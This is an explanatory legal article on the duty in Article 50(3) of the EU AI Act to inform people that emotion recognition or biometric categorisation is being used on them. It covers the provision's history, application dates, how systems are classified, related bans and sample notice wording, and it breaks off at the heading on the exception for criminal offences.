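# Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act: telling people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them

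## What Article 50(3) requires, and since when

Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a transparency rule for two kinds of AI system that work from people's faces, voices or other bodily characteristics. Emotion recognition systems identify or infer people's emotions or intentions. Biometric categorisation systems assign people to categories, such as age groups. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use either kind have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, and to process their personal data in line with EU data protection law.

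Suppose a museum has a camera at the door of an exhibition room that captures each visitor's face, and software that sorts the faces by age group. The museum has no interest in who the visitors are, and they may never notice the camera, but Article 50(3) still requires the museum to inform them, at the latest on entry. The European Commission uses a similar example in its guidelines on Article 50 (the transparency guidelines), *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), and suggests a visible notice at each possible entrance to the room.

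### The wording

The current text of Article 50(3) in the European Commission's online edition of the Act (*Article 50*) is two sentences long. It contains a duty to inform, a duty to process data lawfully, and an exception.

Deployers "shall inform the natural persons exposed thereto of the operation of the system". The same sentence requires them to follow whichever of three EU laws applies when they process personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a museum or a shop, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 to EU institutions, and Directive (EU) 2016/680 to police and prosecutors dealing with crime. An exception to Article 50(3) covers systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating criminal offences, subject to safeguards. The European Commission reads this exception as lifting the duty to inform, so data protection law still applies.

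Article 50(3) does not require consent. A visitor who objects has no right under it to enter unscanned; any such right would have to come from data protection law. A sign also does not make an unlawful system lawful. If the museum used software to read its employees' emotions, the Act's ban on most emotion recognition at work would still apply, however clear the notice.

### Who owes the duty, and for what

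Article 3 of the Act defines the terms. An AI system is, in short, a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition clearly covers software that estimates age from a face, but not simple rule-based automation, for which the European Commission gives the example of a traditional out-of-office e-mail.

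Biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The GDPR's definition also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification, but the AI Act's does not, so the museum is not exempt merely because its software is not used to identify visitors.

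Article 50(3) binds only deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. In the museum's case, the provider is probably a software company, and it owes the visitor no notice under Article 50(3).

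Who counts as the deployer depends on who has "authority" over the system. The European Commission takes this to mean responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, and does not require technical control. A museum that hires a contractor to run the cameras on its behalf, under its responsibility and control, therefore remains the deployer. The museum's guards and curators are not deployers, because they act on its instructions. If the museum built the software in-house, it is both provider and deployer.

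It is harder to tell who the deployer is when the contractor makes the decisions. In the Commission's example, a company that commissions an advertisement, and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By the same logic, a landlord who lets a room to an exhibitor, and takes no part in choosing or using the exhibitor's cameras, should owe no notice. The case of a museum that orders age statistics from an analytics firm is less clear. The museum has decided to have its visitors sorted by age and will use the results, which suggests that it is a deployer even if the firm chose the software.

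### Purpose

The Act's recitals are numbered statements of reasons that come before the articles and help readers interpret them. Under recital 132, people should be told when an AI system uses their biometric data to infer their emotions or intentions or to assign them to categories. Examples of these categories include sex, age, hair colour, ethnic origin and personal interests.

The recital gives few reasons for this duty. The European Commission's explanation is that these systems can intrude on privacy and people should know they are exposed to them. It therefore concludes that the duty applies whether a system analyses people in real time or from recordings afterwards. This makes sense, since analysing a recording reveals as much about a person as analysing them live. On its policy page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the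 Commission adds that people increasingly encounter such systems without knowing it, though it gives no figures.

### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted text

The duty to inform first appeared as Article 52(2) of the Commission's proposal of April 2021. It would have required "users", the proposal's word for deployers, to inform the people exposed to these systems. The paragraph did not mention data protection law, and its exception for criminal offences covered biometric categorisation but not emotion recognition.

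Amnesty International Sverige, the human rights organisation's Swedish section, thought this was far too little. The proposal banned neither kind of system. It classed emotion recognition as high-risk, meaning allowed under strict requirements, only when law enforcement or immigration authorities used it. Amnesty objected that the notice was the only explicit obligation for every other use.

Parliament wanted to require consent as well as notice. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Amendment 485, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, would have required users to inform people "in a timely, clear and intelligible manner" and to obtain their consent before processing their biometric and other personal data. Amendment 488 would have required the notice no later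 than a person's first exposure to the system, with "intervention or flagging procedures" where appropriate.

The museum would have needed each visitor's agreement before the software processed their face, so a sign at the door would not have been enough. A camera that scans everyone who enters can hardly meet that condition. The museum would have had to offer a second entrance without the camera, or drop the system.

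The consent requirement was dropped in negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments and had approved its own position in December 2022, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). The adopted recitals do not explain the change. Parliament's text would have required consent in every case outside the exception. The adopted text requires deployers to process the data in accordance with the same three data protection laws that Parliament had in mind (its amendment misnumbered two of them). For most deployers, the GDPR determines whether consent is necessary, and consent is one of several possible grounds for processing under it.

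Article 50(5) also keeps first exposure as the deadline for informing people, but drops the intervention and flagging procedures. The exception for criminal offences now covers emotion recognition too, and it now requires appropriate safeguards for other people's rights.

### When each rule began to apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply from different dates. Four matter here.

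| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5, including those on most emotion recognition at work and in education and on some biometric categorisation |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50(3), for new and existing systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content under Article 50(2), for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
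| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for biometric systems |

The high-risk rules for biometric systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 as well, but the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The legislators explained in its recitals that late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess AI systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

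Negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council adopted the text on 29 June, according to *The AI Act Omnibus Is Now Law* (2026), an article by the software vendor Modulos. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that it did not change the Act's general application date. Article 50(3) follows that date, so organisations that had heard only that "the AI Act is delayed" could easily have missed that this provision still applied on schedule.

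### Why existing systems get no grace period

Within Article 50, the AI Omnibus gave extra time only for marking AI-generated content, until 2 December 2026, and not for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. In point 153 of the transparency guidelines, the European Commission therefore takes the view that every system in scope had to comply from 2 August 2026, whenever it came onto the market. If the museum installed its camera in 2023, it still needed the sign from 2 August 2026.

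Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This includes older emotion recognition systems, since all those that escape the ban are high-risk. In footnote 50 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that the exemption covers only the high-risk obligations. The transparency obligations apply in addition to these, so on its reading a deployer of an older system must still comply with Article 50(3).

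The Commission's reading is probably right, but the text leaves some doubt. In its 2024 wording, Article 111(2) limits when "this Regulation", not just its high-risk chapter, applies to older high-risk systems. Read literally, that limit would cover Article 50 too. But Article 50(6) treats the transparency duties and the high-risk requirements as separate sets of obligations that apply side by side. The literal reading would also, oddly, let an older emotion recognition system run without any notice while requiring one for an older categorisation system outside the high-risk class. A deployer who relied on the literal reading would risk a fine, while putting up a sign would cost little.

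The guidelines free deployers from labelling deep fakes made before 2 August 2026, but they contain no equivalent rule for footage that an organisation recorded before that date and analyses afterwards. This leaves open whether the people in such footage must be informed. Since the Commission applies Article 50(3) to later analysis of recordings, it is safer to assume that they must be, though informing them may be difficult.

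### What is in force until December 2027

For a lawful emotion recognition system, the postponement leaves Article 50(3) as the main specific obligation under the AI Act until 2 December 2027. The high-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, apply from then. Deployers of certain high-risk systems will then also have a separate duty under Article 26(11) to inform people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Data protection law applies in full throughout. The general duty in Article 4 on staff knowledge of AI also applies throughout, though the AI Omnibus softened it into a duty to take supporting measures.

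This is close to the position that Amnesty criticised in the 2021 proposal, except that the Act now bans some of the most intrusive uses. If Article 111(2) keeps older systems outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design, the notice could remain the Act's main protection for people exposed to those systems well beyond 2027.

### How much weight the guidelines carry

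The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May 2026 and the finished text on 20 July. In July it approved only the content. The covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would be applicable only from then. The duty therefore applied on 2 August even though the guidelines were not yet formally applicable.

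That gap appears to have closed. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. A secondary account reports that they were formally adopted that day as C(2026) 7702 and published in the Official Journal on 12 November as C/2026/6005, but the download page has neither number. The point numbers cited here are from the July text, C(2026) 5054, so anyone quoting them to an authority should first check them against the Official Journal.

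Adoption does not make the guidelines binding. As the European Commission acknowledges in point 5, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may also amend or withdraw the guidelines. They will still matter in practice, because they are addressed to the authorities that enforce Article 50 as well as to companies. Deployers under Article 50(3) also have little other guidance. The official code of practice covers only the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, and the Commission leaves other deployers to work out adequate measures themselves, taking the guidelines into account.

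The guidelines cover Article 50(3) only briefly, in 12 of their 155 points. The European Commission refers readers to its separate guidelines on high-risk systems, published in draft on 19 May 2026, for the detailed meaning of "emotion recognition system" and "biometric categorisation system".

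## Working out whether a system is covered, banned or outside the rule

A call centre installs software that scores each customer's voice for anger, so that supervisors can step into difficult calls. The Act permits this use, and Article 50(3) requires the call centre to tell its customers about it. A manager later uses the same software on the agents to find out which of them lose their temper. The Act bans that use, even if the call centre tells its staff about it.

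Answering five questions in order shows whether a system is covered, banned or outside the rule. Two sets of non-binding European Commission guidelines help to answer them. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026, "the draft high-risk guidelines") use examples to explain emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems. The *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* ("the 2025 guidelines") deal with the bans in Article 5.

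### 1. Does the system work from biometric data?

Article 50(3) does not apply to a system that does not use biometric data, because the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation both depend on such data. Biometric data covers much more than faces and fingerprints. In its draft, the European Commission includes a person's walk, voice, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity.

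Software that infers emotions from the words someone types does not use biometric data, unlike software that infers them from the way the person types. Clothes and accessories are not biometric data either, so a camera that follows a red scarf is outside the rule.

The call-centre software uses tone, pitch and volume, which are biometric data even if the caller stays anonymous. A product that transcribes the call and scores only the words is harder to classify, because the Commission's example concerns typed text and a transcript is derived from a voice. It should fall outside the rule because it infers emotion from words alone, but it is covered if it also scores tone. A deployer relying on this distinction should get the vendor to confirm the inputs in writing.

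Recital 14 gives some support to a narrower reading, because it links the Act's notion of biometric data to the GDPR's stricter definition (*Recital 14*, 2024, a copy of the text published by the German consultancy DATUREX). The Commission does not read the Act that way, and a deployer would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

### 2. Is its purpose to infer emotions or intentions?

Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The European Commission treats the list as open and reads "emotions or intentions" broadly, so a vendor cannot avoid the rule by calling anger an "attitude". One of the Commission's examples is a police body camera that judges from posture, gait and face whether someone is likely to fight, though the exception for criminal offences may remove the duty to inform in that case. Another, almost identical to the call-centre software, is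 a system that gauges customers' satisfaction from their voices, whether for statistics or to decide when to pass them to a human agent.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. The definition therefore does not cover a car system that monitors the driver's eyes and posture for drowsiness, or a system that only detects whether someone is ill.

Attention is harder to classify because the Commission has treated it in two ways. Its draft describes a drowsy driver as one who "loses focus" and treats this as a physical state. Its 2025 guidelines give a system that infers students' interest and attention as an example of banned emotion recognition. The two examples are consistent only if the classification depends on the cause, which is sleepiness in the driver and boredom or engagement in the student. A vendor's "attention score" could measure either, so the deployer needs to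 know which.

Recital 18 also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Software that counts how often a broadcaster's presenters smile at the camera is not an emotion recognition system unless it concludes from the smiles that a presenter is happy. In a call centre, a meter that shows only that a caller is speaking loudly detects an expression, while software that reports "angry" infers an emotion. Renaming the anger score "vocal intensity" would not change its classification if supervisors still used it to find angry customers.

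Systems that assess a crowd's mood can also be hard to classify. The Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a place might not infer the emotions of any individual. But its draft high-risk guidelines classify a concert system as emotion recognition if it screens the faces, voices and movements of individuals to assess the audience's mood. A system that analyses individuals to assess a crowd's mood is therefore not outside the definition just because it reports only an overall result.

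Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended. But Article 50(3) binds the deployer, and a call centre that sets up general-purpose voice software to score anger has itself given the system that purpose. It should assume that the duty applies, even if the vendor does not mention emotions in its brochure.

The European Commission counts a mood-tracking smartwatch as an emotion recognition system even if only the wearer sees the results. But a wearer who uses it privately is not a deployer, so the wearer does not owe the notice. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the transparency guidelines, include the example of a computer game whose players are told that it captures their emotions, which suggests that the company running such a service can be the deployer. If a company only sells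 a watch that does all the analysis itself, Article 50(3) may not require anyone to give notice.

### 3. If not, does it assign people to categories?

The European Commission's *Recital 16* page lists age, sex, eye colour, tattoos, language and personality traits among the categories that count for biometric categorisation. Counting visitors by age group is categorisation even if the purpose is purely statistical, but checking that a traveller matches a passport photo is not, because it confirms an identity.

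This question also matters for systems that count as emotion recognition, because one product can both recognise emotions and categorise people. If the call-centre software uses callers' voices to sort them by age or sex, the call centre is also operating a categorisation system.

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes a system that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The European Commission stresses in its 2025 guidelines that a system must meet both conditions. Under Recital 16, the feature must be one that cannot, for objective technical reasons, be used without the main service, and the operator must not have built it in to get around the Act.

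The recital gives two examples that "could" qualify for the exclusion. One is an online marketplace's filter that analyses a shopper's face or body so that they can preview a product on themselves. The other is a social network's filter that analyses faces so that users can alter their pictures or videos. Neither filter has a use apart from the shop or the network. But the Commission rejects the exclusion for a social media tool that infers users' political orientation from their photos to target political messages. That tool may be ancillary to the advertising, but it is not strictly necessary for technical reasons.

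The article's test seems to be whether the main service needs the categorisation, while the recital's is whether the categorisation can be used without the main service. A shop can sell glasses without a try-on filter, so the filter might fail the article's test if read literally, but it is one of the recital's two examples of features likely to pass. Deployers whose feature closely resembles either example can reasonably rely on the recital, but others have much weaker grounds for doing so.

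A vending machine that estimates a buyer's age before selling tobacco probably does not qualify for the exclusion, because the check is made for a legal reason and the machine could check age in other ways, such as reading an identity card. The exclusion appears only in the definition of biometric categorisation, so it does not apply to emotion recognition. A try-on filter that also recorded whether shoppers looked pleased would be an emotion recognition system.

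### 4. Is the use banned?

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both providers and deployers, so if a call centre uses software to monitor its agents' anger, both the call centre and the vendor that markets the software break the law.

#### The reasons for the ban

Recital 44 cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. According to the recital, the systems have limited reliability, are not specific enough, generalise poorly and can produce discriminatory results. On accuracy, the Commission refers to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues review the problems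 in inferring emotions from facial movements.

These doubts apply just as much to customers as to employees. The ban covers only workplaces and education because workers and students depend on the people who would be watching them. A customer may be able to hang up after hearing a notice, but a call-centre agent who objects risks their job.

#### What counts as a workplace or an educational institution

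The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include shops, museums, cars, building sites and virtual spaces. In its view, the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, so an employer may not use emotion recognition in video interviews.

In the Commission's call-centre example, tracking customers' anger is not prohibited, for instance to help agents cope with it, but tracking the agents' anger is. Both voices are on the same call, so the call centre has to keep them apart, ideally by analysing only the customer's audio channel. Wolters Kluwer's labour-law commentary *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* likewise concludes that deployers need safeguards against detecting workers' emotional states. The Commission is lenient where a system aimed at the public unavoidably picks up staff,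 such as stewards in a stadium. A call centre that could separate the channels but did not would struggle to show that analysing its agents was unavoidable.

If an employer uses customers' anger scores to rate agents, the software still infers only the customers' emotions, so the ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not obviously apply. But a system used to evaluate workers' performance can be high-risk on separate grounds.

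The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, provided that the results do not reach the people who make personnel decisions and do not affect the working relationship. The article contains no training exception, so an employer who relies on this one is relying on the Commission's interpretation, which the Court of Justice might not follow.

In education, the ban covers public and private institutions at all levels, online and in person, and extends to admissions. A language app that infers its users' emotions is banned when a school requires its students to use it, but not when people choose it for themselves. Exam software may track where a student is looking but may not infer that the student is anxious.

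#### The medical and safety exception

The Commission reads this exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means the use of medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. An employer with a valid reason must still show an objective need, consider less intrusive means and ensure the data is not used for anything else.

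A dashboard that monitors workers' stress would be illegal even if its purpose is to prevent burnout. A system that helps an employee with autism can qualify for the medical or safety exception, as can one that detects dangerous stress in someone operating hazardous machinery. The exception lifts only the ban, so the deployer of such an emotion recognition system must still notify the people exposed to it.

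#### Does the ban require biometric data?

Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person". It does not mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system". Read literally, it would also prohibit software that scores agents' typed chat messages for anger.

The Commission reads the biometric limit into the ban, arguing that the ban should have a similar scope to the high-risk and transparency rules, which both use the defined term. Recital 44 supports this reading because it refers to inferences from biometric data when it describes the harm.

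There are also good arguments that the ban is not limited to biometric data. The legislators used the defined term in Article 50(3) and in the high-risk list but not in this ban, and they mentioned biometric data in the next one, Article 5(1)(g). A change of wording usually signals a change of meaning. The imbalance of power is also the same whether an employer analyses an agent's voice or their messages. Nor is it obvious that consistency should only narrow the ban, since the Commission uses the same argument to extend it from emotions to intentions, which the article does not mention either.

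The AI Omnibus does not settle the question. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added two bans to Article 5, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but left point (f) unchanged. The Commission's reading is defensible and authorities will probably start from it, but an employer who scores staff messages for emotion is taking a real legal risk. Article 50(3) is clearer. It uses the defined term "emotion recognition system", so analysing text alone does not trigger the duty to give notice.

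#### Race, beliefs and sexual orientation

Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation that sorts individuals to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban applies everywhere, including in shops and on social media. It does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that training data represent different groups fairly, and it allows some categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement.

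Ethnic origin is not on the list, so the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines treat an airport system that sorts passengers by ethnic origin as high-risk rather than banned. Because race and ethnic origin are hard to tell apart, a deployer would have to explain convincingly why such a system does not infer race.

#### Notice does not cure a banned use

The European Commission states in its transparency guidelines that complying with Article 50(3) does not make a system lawful. The call centre cannot make its monitoring of agents lawful with a poster, a contract clause or a signed consent form, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for people who know about the monitoring or agree to it. It can comply only by switching that function off.

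A use that these two bans don't cover may still break another rule. For example, emotion recognition in advertising can fall under the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

### 5. Is it high-risk?

The answer does not change the duty to inform. It determines whether the stricter high-risk requirements will also apply from 2 December 2027.

The transparency guidelines treat every emotion recognition system that escapes the ban as high-risk. DATUREX (2024) reproduces recital 54, which also says that such systems "should be classified as high-risk". But Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any of four conditions:

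- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission accepts that this filter can in principle apply to emotion recognition, so the two sets of guidelines differ, at least in their wording.

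In practice, few if any emotion recognition systems should qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. It excludes any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Biometric data are personal data by definition, and concluding that someone is angry is an evaluation of that person. Software that checks a researcher's finished notes on the emotions of people in recorded interviews might count as improving completed human work, but it would still have to evaluate each interviewee. The call-centre software is an easier case because it scores individual customers and helps to decide how staff treat them. The word "all" in the transparency guidelines overstates the law, but a deployer can safely plan as if it were correct.

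If a vendor claims the exemption, the draft guidelines require it to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which the deployer can check. The exemption would remove only the high-risk obligations, so Article 50(3) would still apply.

Biometric categorisation is high-risk only if it infers characteristics that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. Excluding the banned categories, these are mainly ethnic origin, genetic data and health. A system that sorts patients by stage of disease from the way they walk is high-risk. Age and gender are not on the GDPR's list, so under the draft a system that estimates them is not high-risk on this ground. It may still be high-risk on another ground, such as assessing risks posed by people at a border. The transparency guidelines nevertheless apply Article 50(3) to age and gender classification, so a deployer may owe a notice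 even if the vendor's data sheet describes the system as not high-risk.

The high-risk guidelines do not appear to be final. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, on its AI Act help site, still refers to the "draft Guidelines". A deployer that used one of the draft's examples to decide whether it owes a notice should record the version and check the example again once the final text is out.

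### Results for eight systems

The table assumes that an organisation is the deployer and that the exception for criminal offences does not apply. The high-risk column covers only the biometric grounds.

| System | What it is under the Act | Banned? | High-risk? | Notice under Article 50(3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software scoring customers' voices for anger | Emotion recognition | No | Yes | Yes |
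| The same software scoring agents' voices | Emotion recognition | Yes | Irrelevant, as the use is illegal | Notice cannot make it lawful |
| Software scoring typed customer messages for anger | Neither, as it uses no biometric data | No; doubtful if turned on staff | No | No |
| Driver-fatigue monitor | Neither, as fatigue is a physical state | No | No | No |
| Mood-tracking smartwatch | Emotion recognition | No, unless an employer or school uses it without a medical or safety reason | Yes | Yes |
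| Vending machine estimating buyers' age from their faces | Biometric categorisation | No | No | Yes |
| Voice-based AI companion | Emotion recognition if meant to infer feelings from the user's voice; not if it uses only the words | No, with the same caveat as the smartwatch | Yes, if it reads the voice for feelings | Yes, if it reads the voice for feelings |
| Try-on filter in an online marketplace | Probably an excluded ancillary feature | No | No | Probably not |

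## Telling the people exposed, and the exception for criminal offences

A deployer whose system is lawful and falls under Article 50(3) has to tell people that the system is running. Article 50(5) adds only that the information must be clear, distinguishable, accessible and on time. Most of the detail on how to inform people comes from the transparency guidelines, but the Commission wrote some of it with chatbots or deep fakes in mind, and that part applies here only by analogy.

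### Who must give the notice

The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that decides whether and how to use the system, even if that organisation is outside the EU. A foreign deployer comes under the Act if someone uses the system's output in the EU, though the European Commission limits this to use that the deployer foresees. A studio in Seoul that runs an online game for players in France and adapts it to their moods must therefore notify them.

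It is less clear whether the Act applies when the people are in the EU but the results are used elsewhere. If a company with no European office estimates the ages of European visitors to its website through their webcams, and only its staff in Chicago see the results, then arguably nobody uses the output in the Union and the Act would not apply. The Commission's example of a foreign deployer does not resolve this, because it involves a company whose deep-fake advertisement appears in the Union.

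The duty still applies when the software is free and open-source, because the Act's exemption for such software does not cover systems that fall under Article 50. The exemption for testing a system before it goes on the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a shop trialling a camera on its customers still has to inform them. The Act does not apply to a system that a university develops and uses solely for scientific research, though data protection law and research ethics still apply.

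The mood-tracking watch remains a hard case. The private wearer does not have to give notice, and the company has to only if it has enough authority over the system. The wearer switches the mood feature on, but the company decides what the feature infers. If the analysis runs on the company's servers, the company also controls the results and may reuse them.

A company that keeps running the service in this way is therefore probably a deployer. A company that sells a self-contained watch and never sees the results probably is not, but then the only person exposed is the one who switched the feature on. A company in doubt can add a one-sentence notice to the set-up screen. The private-use exemption does not cover someone who regularly earns money from the activity, so a fitness coach who reads clients' moods from their watches has to tell them.

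### Who must receive it, and what it must state

Deployers must inform everyone exposed, including children. In a shop, that means staff as well as customers if the camera analyses both. Article 50(1), the rule for chatbots, has an exception when it is obvious that the other party is an AI system, but Article 50(3) has no such exception. A cigarette machine that estimates age therefore needs a notice even if most buyers would guess what its camera is for.

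The European Commission counts first exposure separately for each person, so a sign has to stay up, and an announcement at opening time is not enough. Strictly, a call centre should also repeat its message if someone else in the household takes over the phone and the software starts to score that person's voice.

The notice need only state that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating. The European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the deployer does not have to explain why the system is being used. Data protection law does require deployers to state the purpose, so most will have to publish it somewhere anyway.

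Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, appears to ask for more. The English version of its guidance, *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, says deployers must inform people of "how the system operates". This may be a translation error, since the same page calls the AI Act the "Act on Biometric Identification". A deployer in Slovenia can satisfy both readings by adding a few words on what the system does.

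Those few words are a good idea everywhere. The European Commission's examples of the computer game and the exhibition room both go slightly beyond the minimum. The game's message, a pop-up in the centre of the screen before launch, mentions the player's face as well as the emotions captured, and the exhibition notice mentions the visitor's face and age group. Few visitors would understand a notice that read "Biometric categorisation system in operation", although it would use the Act's own term.

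### When and how to give it

People must be told no later than the moment they are first exposed to the system. If it uses a camera, they must be able to read the sign before they walk into view. On a phone call, the software should not start scoring until the announcement has finished. For video that contains deep fakes, the European Commission advises repeating the disclosure if people are likely to miss the beginning. Repeating the notice would also suit a concert where half the audience arrives after the opening announcement.

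The deployer chooses the form of the notice. The Commission mentions writing, standardised icons, speech or a combination, and says the choice should take into account the place, the people likely to be there, the length and type of exposure, and any existing relationship with them. A sign suits a place that strangers walk through. A pop-up is better where people are already looking at a screen, because the deployer can hold back the system until the message has appeared. Speech suits phone calls, but people cannot go back to it later. An icon works across languages only if people already know it, so it is safest next to words. A gym can e-mail its members in advance, but a day guest still needs a sign.

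Whatever form the information takes, people must be able to notice it, understand it easily and tell it apart from everything around it. The European Commission therefore rejects a disclosure that appears only in a manual, under layers of menus or in terms of use, which people often do not read. In its advice on chatbots, it also warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often ("banner blindness"), but it cites no research there on how many people notice or understand such messages. A shop can get some evidence by asking a few dozen customers on their way out whether they knew about the camera, and it needs to change the sign if most did not.

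Where children are part of the target audience, the Commission wants the text to be short, simple and in the country's official language, with pictures or characters where they help. A toy shop should plan for this from the start. A wine merchant has less reason to, but a child who comes in with a parent is still entitled to be informed.

Two EU directives set accessibility requirements, one for public bodies' websites and apps (2016/2102) and the other for certain products and services (2019/882). In point 144 of the guidelines, the European Commission states that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements of its own. But in point 142 it treats information as clear only if it is accessible to the person concerned, including people with disabilities. A deployer who relied on point 144 alone could therefore meet every accessibility rule and still fail the test of clarity. For example, a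 paper sign in a small shop may fall under neither directive, but a blind customer couldn't read it. A short recorded message at the door would solve this cheaply.

### A notice for a shop entrance

A shop has a screen at its entrance that shows advertisements. A camera in the screen estimates each customer's age, and software picks the advertisement accordingly. The shop could put up this sign:

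> **The screen at this entrance estimates your age.** Its camera analyses your face and places you in an age group. For information about your data, scan this code or ask at the till.

The first two lines are enough for Article 50(3), and the third leads to the information that data protection law requires. The sign should be outside every entrance with such a screen, where people see it before they come within the camera's range. It should be in large type and at a height where a wheelchair user can read it.

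| Faulty version | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "We use AI to improve your visit." | Customers do not learn that a camera analyses their faces or that software sorts them by age. In its advice on chatbots, the European Commission rejects the similar phrase "Services on this website use AI". |
| "CCTV in operation for your safety." | Customers will expect an ordinary security recording. The sign does not mention age estimation, and it gives the wrong impression of what the camera is for. |
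| The correct text, in small print at the bottom of the screen | By the time customers are close enough to read it, the camera has already estimated their age. The advertisement above it also draws their attention away. |

### Recordings analysed later

The European Commission applies the duty to systems that analyse recordings afterwards, but people must be told no later than when they are first exposed to the system. If a shop decides in March to estimate the ages of people it filmed in January, it is not obvious when those people were first exposed.

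It makes more sense to treat exposure as beginning when the system processes the recording, because Article 50(3) refers to people exposed to the *system*, and in January the shop was using only a camera. The shop can then still comply if it informs people before it runs the analysis. If exposure meant being filmed, the shop would already be too late, and Article 50(3) would in effect ban any analysis that a deployer had not planned before it started recording. Nothing in the Act suggests that the legislators wanted this. The Commission does not address when exposure begins, so some risk remains.

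A deployer's practical options depend on whether it can reach the people concerned. A call centre may have contact details for its customers, so it can write to them first and then analyse only the calls of those it has reached. A shop usually doesn't know who walked past its camera. It could put a notice at the door and on its website, but a tourist who visited once, before the notices went up, will see neither.

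Article 50(3) has no exemption for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort. The safest course for the shop is to put up a sign and analyse only footage recorded after that. A shop that only wants to count visitors may not need such a system. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission accepts that thermal cameras that only count people do not rely on biometric data.

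An organisation that may want to analyse its recordings later should say so on its camera sign from the start. "We may later use software to estimate your age from these recordings" would probably be enough, but "We may use recordings for analysis" is too vague to inform anyone.

### A second notice for some high-risk systems

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) requires a separate notice telling people that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. This duty applies only to the systems listed in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Recital 93, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions and the right to an explanation. A notice that only meets Article 50(3) would therefore not satisfy Article 26(11).

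The European Commission allows deployers to combine the two notices. A call centre that uses anger scores to decide when a supervisor takes over a call could announce, "Software analyses your voice for anger and helps us decide when a supervisor should join." The call centre would also have to mention any right to an explanation. The shop with the age-estimating screen would have to give only the first notice, because its system is not high-risk.

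Under Article 26(7), employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, such as a lawful one that detects dangerous stress in crane operators.

### The exception for criminal offences

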